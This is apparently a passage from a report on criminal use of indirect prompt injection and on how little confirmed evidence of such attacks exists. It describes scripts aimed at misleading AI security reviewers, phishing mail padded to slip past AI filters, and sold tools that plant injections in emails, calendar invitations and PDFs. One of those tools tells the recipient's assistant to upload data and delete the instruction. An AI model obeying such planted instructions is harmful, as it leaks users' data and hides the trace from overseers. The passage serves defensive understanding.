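Several other attempts targeted AI systems that judge content. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes real scripts, found in March, containing text meant to mislead its automated security review. The security company Sublime Security saw phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text, in one case a whole romance novel, apparently to get them past AI filters. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* quotes one of the company's engineers as saying "We did not see it work". These attackers wanted a wrong verdict on their own scripts or emails, a simpler goal than getting an assistant to use its tools.

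Criminals can also buy injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes four programs, advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month, that put injections in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. One generates an invitation containing an instruction for the recipient's assistant to upload data and then delete the instruction. A calendar may add such an invitation before anyone accepts it. None of the four programs is specifically for chat channels, but a bot can easily bring an email or invitation into a channel.

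Advertisements for injection tools show that sellers expect to find buyers, but they don't show that the tools work. Proofpoint doubts that agents would read the injection in one sample PDF, because of where it sits in the file. Rapid7, writing about criminal AI tools more generally, notes little independent verification of what several of them can do. Cybersecurity Dive gives the same price for the injection tools, but it takes the figure from Proofpoint's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the price.

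None of these reports identifies a victim who lost money or data to an indirect prompt injection, and none describes a confirmed criminal attack through a workplace chat channel. The best-known case in such a channel is still the researchers' 2024 demonstration on Slack AI. There may have been losses that these reports don't cover.

Google's search of Common Crawl could not have found an attack in a private channel, because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login. A victim may not recognise the attack either, because the connected service records a valid request from the assistant's own account. If the company kept no copy of what the model read, an injection can look like an ordinary mistake by the assistant. Companies that do work out what happened often have little reason to publish it.

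OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications shows the same gap between concern and evidence. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says companies work hard to stop injections, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried. Proofpoint's view is closer to the second explanation, that attackers have had little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well.
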